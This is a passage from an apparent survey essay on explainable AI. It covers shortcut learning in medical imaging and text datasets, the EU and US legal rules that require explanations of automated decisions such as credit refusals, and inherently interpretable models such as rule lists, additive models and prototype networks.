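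Their worry about other faults seems justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on 14,199 patients from the project. It reproduced the asthma effect, and in it chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The original study had recognised neither of the last two effects. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this.

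### Shortcuts in images

The asthma pattern was easy to describe once someone had seen it, because it involved a named input. In images, a shortcut can be almost anything that differs between two groups of pictures.

For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

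The results from the first two institutions already suggested that the network was using the hospital to rank patients. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so recognising the hospital helped greatly to rank the patients. A trivial model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861.

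Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that it relied heavily on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because much of the rest of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

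They then tested whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the network to rely on the hospital. They put together several groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, but the share of cases from each institution varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
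| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks that did better on data from their own hospitals did worse in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because other differences between the hospitals may have contributed to that drop, including how readily they labelled an X-ray as pneumonia. The Indiana figures are also imprecise because they include only 39 positive cases, and networks trained at a single institution did not do significantly worse there.

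Using data from only one hospital doesn't remove the risk. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with perfect accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours.

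During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups combined X-rays from different sources in an even riskier way. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical detector. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and its 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. When the researchers tested the detector on X-rays from Spain, it lost half its predictive performance.

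DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to look for the cause. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the left-right markers, drawn-on arrows, or the image's edges. They then checked the maps by experiment. Giving an X-ray the marker style typical of the source of the COVID-positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

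Testing on outside data can miss shortcuts as well. The difference in positioning also existed in the Spanish data, so a detector could still use it there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Some shortcuts might work in every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays labelled as a collapsed lung show the chest drain that doctors inserted to treat it. A network that learned to detect drains could score well almost anywhere but miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

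It is unclear whether the COVID-19 detectors affected any patients. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that multiple hospitals deployed one of them, COVID-Net, but perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or non-existent, because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

A good average score can also hide errors that mostly affect one group of people. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes networks trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, that consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling. In these photographs, wearing a necktie correlates strongly with gender. Saliency maps helped Stefanowski's team find the bias. The team then used several methods to stop the networks from relying on it, and most of these improved standard measures of fairness between groups.

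### Shortcuts in text

Natural language inference is a standard test of how well models understand text. The model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors, possibly true that the dogs are chasing a stick, and definitely false that they are sitting on a couch. Researchers built a large dataset called SNLI by showing premises to crowd workers and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

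Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time, but it was right 67.0% of the time. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label.

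The crowd workers often wrote false hypotheses by adding a word such as "nobody" or by describing someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. They often wrote true ones by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, because the sample answer for a true hypothesis included "animals" and "outdoors", which both turned out to be strong clues.

Models that could see both sentences also seemed to benefit from these clues. Gururangan and colleagues tested three leading models, and the best answered 86.5% of the SNLI questions correctly. It got 93.4% of the questions right where the hypothesis-only classifier had also been right, but 72.7% of the rest. Since 72.7% is still far better than guessing, the model probably used the premise too, but its overall score exaggerated how well it could reason from one sentence to another.

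Removing the easy questions can create new clues. If researchers delete every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word becomes a sign that a hypothesis is true or possibly true. The problem is also widespread. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better on six of ten datasets than always guessing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different language models produce similar clues.

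People use language models for critical tasks in medicine, finance and law. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025) want explanations in these fields partly to reveal biases that models have learned, such as translating "doctor" as male and "nurse" as female.

### What follows from the cases

In each of these cases, a good score on familiar data hid a fault, but that doesn't mean a critical system must explain every output. Without needing an explanation of any output, Zech and colleagues exposed the network's weakness by testing it in Indiana, and Gururangan and colleagues found the clues in the text by withholding the premise.

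Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset without examining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 patients from the others, a diagnostic model could use the same property as a shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. However, each detector can find only the kind of shortcut that its designers thought of.

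The asthma case is the hardest one for researchers who reply that better testing would therefore be enough. A test at another hospital would have confirmed the rule if that hospital also sent asthmatics to intensive care. A decisive test would have meant sending some asthmatics home to see how many died, which would be unethical. When a test would put patients at risk, inspecting the model may be the only safe way to find the fault.

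DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence supports investigating what a model relies on before a hospital uses it, but gives less support to putting a saliency map next to every patient's X-ray. Some of their maps highlighted the lungs, and a doctor who saw only one of those might have trusted a detector that relied mostly on shortcuts.

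Someone also has to recognise the fault that an explanation shows. The asthma rule stood out because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A difference in sharpness affects the whole image, so a heatmap would not make it obvious.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

People also want explanations for reasons other than finding faults in a model, and some of these do require explaining individual outputs.

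Developers and hospital safety staff looking for faults need a global explanation, which they can check by experiment. A doctor deciding whether to act on one output needs a local explanation in clinical terms. Stefanowski argues that physicians must be able to check the clinical logic of an output before they begin a high-risk treatment. Murtaza proposes generating a realistic image of what the patient's scan should look like, so that a radiologist can compare it with the actual scan and see which differences mattered.

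Someone affected by a decision usually wants to know what would have changed it. Stefanowski describes counterfactual explanations, which identify the smallest changes to the input that would lead to a different output. Suppose the lender from the earlier example requires a score of at least 7. The applicant with an income of $40,000 and one missed payment scored 5. She would qualify if she earned $50,000, which would raise her score to 7, or if she had no missed payment, which would raise it to 8.

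The first explanation gives her a goal. She can't undo a missed payment, so the second is useless as advice, but she needs it if her record is wrong, because it shows that correcting the mistake would get her the loan. If the lender offered only the first, she would find it harder to contest the decision. According to Stefanowski, even very similar methods can produce quite different counterfactuals, so the choice of method can affect what an applicant learns. Neither explanation would show whether the lender treats people like her unfairly, which takes evidence from many decisions. Some laws give people a right to an explanation, but a lender could comply without giving every applicant the one most useful to them.

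Explanations can also help establish who is responsible for a decision. Stefanowski points out that medical responsibility lies with people, so doctors need evidence they can understand to justify what they do. If a patient is harmed, a hospital or court will want to know what the doctor saw at the time and whether it should have made her doubt the network's output. A better explanation produced months later can't show whether the doctor acted reasonably, though it may show what was wrong with the network.

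After an accident, investigators want to know what caused it and how to prevent another. In the case of a self-driving car, they need a different kind of explanation from the one a regulator needs before the car goes on sale, because they can concentrate on one situation. Luo and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain every judgement a self-driving car could make, and recommend limiting explanations to particular systems or situations.

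In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) use a simulated car to show that explaining how to reproduce a crash is different from explaining how to avoid it. A neural network steers the car along a track with obstacles, and in their example the car hits obstacle 6. To find which obstacles are enough to reproduce the crash, they start with an empty track and put obstacles back. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough. Engineers can keep those three and vary the rest of the scene to generate more examples of a rare failure.

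Removing obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 together are also enough to cause it. To find out what would prevent the crash, the researchers start with the full track and remove obstacles. Removing both 1 and 3 works, although those two obstacles alone would not cause the crash.

The method needs only repeated simulations and no access to the network's parameters. It therefore explains the crash in terms of the obstacles' positions but does not explain why the network steered as it did. It also counts a crash as avoided even if the car hits a different obstacle, so engineers would still have to check that the car reaches the end of the track.

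## What the law requires to be explained

European and American law both entitle people to reasons for some decisions made with software. The rules differ in who must give the reasons, who receives them and how much the reasons must reveal. In the European Union, the two main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. US federal law has narrower rules for fields such as credit and medical software.

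### The GDPR and the "right to explanation"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

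Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from a person to give them information about its processing when it does so. Article 14 imposes a similar duty on a company that gets the data from someone else, and Article 15 lets the person request the information, even after a decision. For decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

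None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Only Recital 71 does, and it is part of the preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles but which creates no rights of its own. Researchers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation.

Goodman and Flaxman argued in 2016 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would effectively create a right to explanation. They said an adequate explanation would at least show how the input features relate to the predictions, so that people could find out which features matter most, or whether belonging to a minority affects the chance of getting a loan.

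Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. A company has to give the Article 13 and 14 information before it makes any decision, so that information can only be about the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought it should have the same meaning. They also pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. They read the law as giving people a limited right to be informed, but accepted that courts might later go further.

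### Who has to explain a credit score

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first had to deal with the fact that one company calculates a score and another uses it. According to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a German bank refused a woman a loan because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

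The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation. The agency would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it had never seen how the score was calculated.

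Agencies can therefore owe explanations directly to people who were never their customers, but only if the score plays a large enough part in the outcome. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the Court left it to the German court to decide whether the score had determined this refusal and whether an exception to the ban on automated decisions applied.

### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation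 must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data to reach a specific result. This largely settles the earlier dispute in favour of Goodman and Flaxman, since Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of their own case, at least for decisions within the scope of Article 22.

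The Court held that sending the customer a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sending a deep network's weights would therefore not be enough either. The company must explain which personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

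That is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. A company can find counterfactuals for a deep network by changing the inputs and running it again, so it can give this kind of explanation without following the network's computation. But the explanation must also describe the procedure "actually applied", so a convincing story about some other procedure is not enough. In the surveys' terms, the explanation has to be faithful as well as understandable.

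A company can't automatically refuse the request because of a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. The customer can therefore get a useful explanation without seeing the algorithm. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret, but the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

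### The AI Act

The GDPR right has a large gap because it applies only to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer seriously reviews each application and treats the score as only one factor, Article 22 may not apply. The AI Act covers many such decisions, even if a person makes the final decision, because its duties depend on how risky the system's use is.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including scoring people's creditworthiness and certain uses in employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Medical devices and other regulated products can be high-risk under a separate rule.

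Article 13 requires the company that develops a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it (the deployers) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. The provider owes these duties to deployers, such as lenders or hospitals, and not directly to applicants or patients.

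Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods", which could include post-hoc explanations.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of a system in Annex III, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the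 same right. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are regulated products, so it would not normally give a patient an explanation of what an X-ray classifier found.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 13 and 14, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products.

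The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation therefore already exists.

Article 86 may give people very little in practice for now. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring. But even if she is right, the lender's duty to tell her it used such a system doesn't start until December 2027, and neither does the developer's duty to give the lender the information it needs for an explanation.

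The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates, unless the systems' designs change significantly afterwards. The exemption is from "this Regulation", not just the postponed duties, so it appears to cover Article 86 too. A private lender that introduces a scoring system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might never owe an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities get a similar exemption, but only until August 2030.

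Bulgarian courts asked the EU's Court of Justice about Article 86 before the amendment. In a case between a telecoms company and a customer, one court asked whether consumers can find out how an automated decision works and what information it uses (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad*, 2025). According to Covington's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the court also asked whether it can order the company to produce the source code. In another case, according to EU Law Radar, the court asked whether it would be enough for an expert to have checked the AI's result using professional experience, which would give the person affected an assurance instead of reasons. In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither case could yet succeed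 on the basis of Article 86.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before anyone used deep networks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle an applicant to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The lender must either include these reasons in its notice or tell the applicant that she can request them. This applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not specific enough.

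The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

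Choosing the principal reasons can be difficult even for a simple model. The commentary accepts several methods, two of which compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average. One uses the average for people who only just qualified, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The applicant from the earlier example scored 5 and needed 7. With some invented averages, the two methods give these results:

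| | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Her points | 8 | −3 |
| Average for people who only just qualified | 8.5 | −1.5 |
| Her shortfall against them | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average for all applicants | 12 | −1.5 |
| Her shortfall against them | 4 | 1.5 |

The first method ranks the missed payment as her main problem, and the second ranks her income. A lender could list both here, but with thirty factors and room to list only four, the reasons she sees would depend on the method. Choosing a method is harder with a deep network because it doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each factor. The lender would need an attribution method, and different attribution methods can rank the factors differently.

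The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders that use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary of the circular. The CFPB also warned that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders not to choose a reason from the government's sample form unless it was the real one.

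The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that this did not change the law, because guidance never had the force of law and the withdrawal notice identified no error in any particular document (NCLC, 2025). The group has an interest in that conclusion, but it is right that the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B. The withdrawal did remove an official statement of how that duty applies to black-box models, which lenders could have consulted and applicants could have cited in a dispute.

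### Clinical software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from US medical device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must enable clinicians to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when they diagnose or treat a patient.

Suppose a program reads a patient's record and recommends a drug. If it shows the doctor which test results and published guidelines support the recommendation, so that she can check them and reach her own conclusion, it may be exempt from regulation as a medical device. If it gives only a recommendation and a probability, it is a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

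The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier remains a device subject to FDA review however well it explains its output. The statute does not require explanations for that review, because the independent-review condition applies only to the exemption. A manufacturer can therefore seek permission to sell a black-box classifier by providing evidence of how well it performs.

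The FDA revised its nonbinding guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To allow independent review, it recommends that developers describe in plain language the data behind the software, the logic of its algorithm and the results of clinical validation. The 2022 version generally treated programs that offer a single recommendation as devices. The main change is that the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for these programs if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Doctors still need to be able to review the basis of that recommendation.

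### One refused loan under each rule

Suppose that a credit agency calculates the applicant's score with a deep network instead of the linear model, and that she gets the same score and the same refusal. Testing the network shows that, as before, an income of $50,000 or a clean record would have been enough. The lender and the agency could satisfy the different rules as follows:

| Rule | Who owes the explanation | What would probably be enough |
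|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | The company that makes the automated decision, to the applicant, without a request | A notice that an automated score based on income and payment history may lead to a refusal |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The agency, if the lender draws strongly on its score, to the applicant on request | The data it used, how it used them, and the two changes that would have led to approval |
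| AI Act, Article 13, from December 2027 | The developer, to the lender | Instructions on how to interpret a score of 5 and when scores are unreliable |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | The developer, to the lender's staff who oversee the system | A design that lets them interpret the score and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86, where it applies | The lender, to the applicant on request | The part the score played in the refusal, and the main reasons for it |
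| Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | "Insufficient income" and "missed payment", if these were the real principal reasons |

The American notice gives a refused loan applicant the least information, since it doesn't have to state how much more income she needed. But it covers every refusal, including those a loan officer makes without software, so she doesn't have to show that a machine decided. The European explanation is more useful if she wants to apply again, but she may first have to show how much the lender relied on her credit score.

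### Whether any rule requires an interpretable model

The law adopts none of the surveys' definitions of interpretability. The standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case is closest to Doshi-Velez and Kim's "understandable terms", but it also requires the explanation to be true of the procedure the company used. Regulation B also requires true reasons but accepts a bare list of factors, which is roughly what attribution provides. The test for clinical software depends on whether a doctor can check a recommendation for herself. Evidence for the recommendation is therefore important, so the test is partly about justification in Miller's sense.

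None of these rules requires transparency in Lipton's sense. The Court of Justice even held that a description of every step does not count as an explanation for a customer. The rules also do not expressly require an inherently interpretable model, one built so that people can follow its computation. A lender may use a deep network and explain its outputs afterwards.

Because the stated reasons must be true, lenders still have an incentive to choose simpler models. With a linear model, a lender can prove by arithmetic that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 3 points. With a deep network, it has to show that its explanation method identified the real reasons. If it can't, it risks breaking the law even when it was right to refuse the loan.

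## The view that critical tasks call for models people can follow

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to explain a deep network's outputs afterwards when the stakes are high, even where the law allows it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build inherently interpretable models instead.

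### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a simpler model that imitates a black box. She argues that such a model must sometimes be wrong. If it always agreed with the black box, people could make their decisions with the simple model and would not need the black box. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody reading the explanation for one person can tell whether it is wrong.

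Even a model that closely imitates another may rely on different features. American courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

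Saliency maps have a different weakness. They show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin gives two maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

The argument that explanations must be wrong works well against explanations that imitate a model, but not all explanations do. A counterfactual such as "You would have qualified with an income of $50,000" can be exactly true of a deep network. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals aren't enough. A judge who thinks a crime was unusually serious needs to know whether the risk score already takes that into account, and she would know if she could see the whole model. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not take it into account, and many judges may be unaware of this.

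### Rule lists and point scores

When the data are a table of named features, an interpretable model can be very short. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following list from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
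- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS make each kind of error at similar rates on the Florida data. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, which makes data-entry mistakes likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

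share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ is the amount each rule adds to a list's score. At λ = 0.01, a three-rule list that is wrong 33% of the time scores 0.36 and a ten-rule list that is wrong 30% of the time scores 0.40, so the algorithm prefers the shorter one. Trying every possible list could take impractically long, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them in advance, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

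A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces point scores like those doctors use. Its model for predicting arrest within three years of release adds a point for being 18 to 24, adds another for having at least two prior arrests, and subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of two points means a 73.1% risk of arrest.

The comparison with COMPAS supports only part of Rudin's case. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The Florida result therefore shows that courts could do without a secret and complicated score, but it is not evidence that three rules can replace a deep network that reads X-rays.

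### Additive models

Many risks rise and fall gradually, which a handful of rules captures poorly. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which is the probability of "yes" for a yes-or-no question. The function g converts that probability to a scale where contributions can be added, b is a constant, and each f is the curve for one input. The lender's linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

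Suppose the lender now predicts the probability p that a borrower will default. It uses g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), with b = −2, and an income of $40,000 contributes 0.3. Training produces this curve for missed payments:

| Missed payments | Contribution | Predicted risk at an income of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 18% |

A loan officer notices that the predicted risk falls after the third missed payment. She finds out that the lender used to put customers on a repayment plan at that point, so fewer of them defaulted. This is the same kind of fault as the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. She changes the last contribution to 1.2, which raises the predicted risk to 38%. This changes predictions only for people with three missed payments, because the model doesn't use that number for anyone else.

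The correction still requires judgement. She cannot get the figure of 1.2 from the data, because everyone who missed three payments got a plan. If the model also has an input for late fees, the curve for fees may contain part of the same pattern, and she would have to find it there too.

Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern way to learn such curves. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it cycles repeatedly through the inputs. At each step, it fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one input. The trees for each input add up to that input's curve. The EBM also searches for pairs of inputs that matter jointly and gives each such pair its own term.

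Liyanage and Thayasivam trained EBMs to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. When they penalised settings that led to different rates of positive predictions for men and women, the average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.928 compared with 0.929. This doesn't prove that the new model is fair, because harmless-looking inputs can carry the same information as a sensitive one, as Leblanc (2023) points out in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*.

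### Prototype networks for images

A curve for each pixel would be useless, so interpretable image models need other units. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, start from how people justify a difficult identification. A birdwatcher might say that a bird's head looks like the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. Their network, ProtoPNet, classifies birds by making comparisons of this kind:

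1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a vector.
2. The network measures the distance d between every patch and every stored prototype. A prototype is the vector of a patch from a training photograph, such as one woodpecker's head. Each of the 200 species has ten.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. The similarity is large when d is close to zero and shrinks towards zero as d grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match in the photograph.
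4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched one prototype with a similarity score of 6.499, and the wing matched another with a score of 4.392. A person can compare each part of the photograph with its prototype and check the sum.

Training has three stages. The network first learns vectors that place some patch of each photograph close to a prototype of the right species and keep its patches away from the prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from the same species, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the scores depend mainly on resemblance to the right species rather than to the wrong ones.

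ProtoPNet uses its prototypes in the calculation, so every case it shows played a role in the result. Kenny and Keane instead leave the network unchanged and find similar training cases afterwards.

The design's weakness is that people can follow how the similarity scores are added up, but not why two images are scored as similar. The vectors being compared come from ordinary convolutional layers, which remain a black box. Two heads might match because of their colour, their shape or the lighting, and people can't tell which from the pictures alone. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds another method to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes, which is the kind of second explanation that Rudin wanted to avoid.

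Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the similarities make sense. The patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. When the closest patches come from a mixture of species, the prototype usually shows background, and the network can drop that prototype automatically. But albatross heads resemble each other in many ways, so this evidence doesn't show which resemblance the network uses.

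The difference could matter a great deal in medicine. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a chest X-ray can be enough to identify the hospital where it was taken. A prototype might therefore show a cloudy patch of lung, while the model matches new images to it because they came from the same scanner.

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes also tend to repeat the same few concepts. Their method takes features from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a wide range of images, and groups them into clusters that represent distinct parts. This makes the explanations more varied, but the features still come from a network nobody can follow.

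### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. One network predicts concepts that people have chosen and can understand, and a second predicts the label from those concepts alone.

For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be "cloudy patch" and "fluid at the base of the lung", each with a value from 0 to 1. Suppose the second network is a simple formula, 3 × cloudy + 2 × fluid − 2, on the same scale as the lender's additive model. If cloudy is 0.9 and fluid is 0.1, the formula gives 0.9, or a 71% probability of pneumonia. A radiologist who sees that the "cloudy patch" is only the shadow of a rib can set its value to 0, a correction she can't make to a heatmap, and the probability falls to 14%.

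The second network's reasoning can also take the form of a logical rule. In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) train networks that produce a formula over the concepts for each class. In their example, a classifier's formula for "wolf" is "snow and tree", so a reader can see that the classifier has learned to recognise the background in its training photographs.

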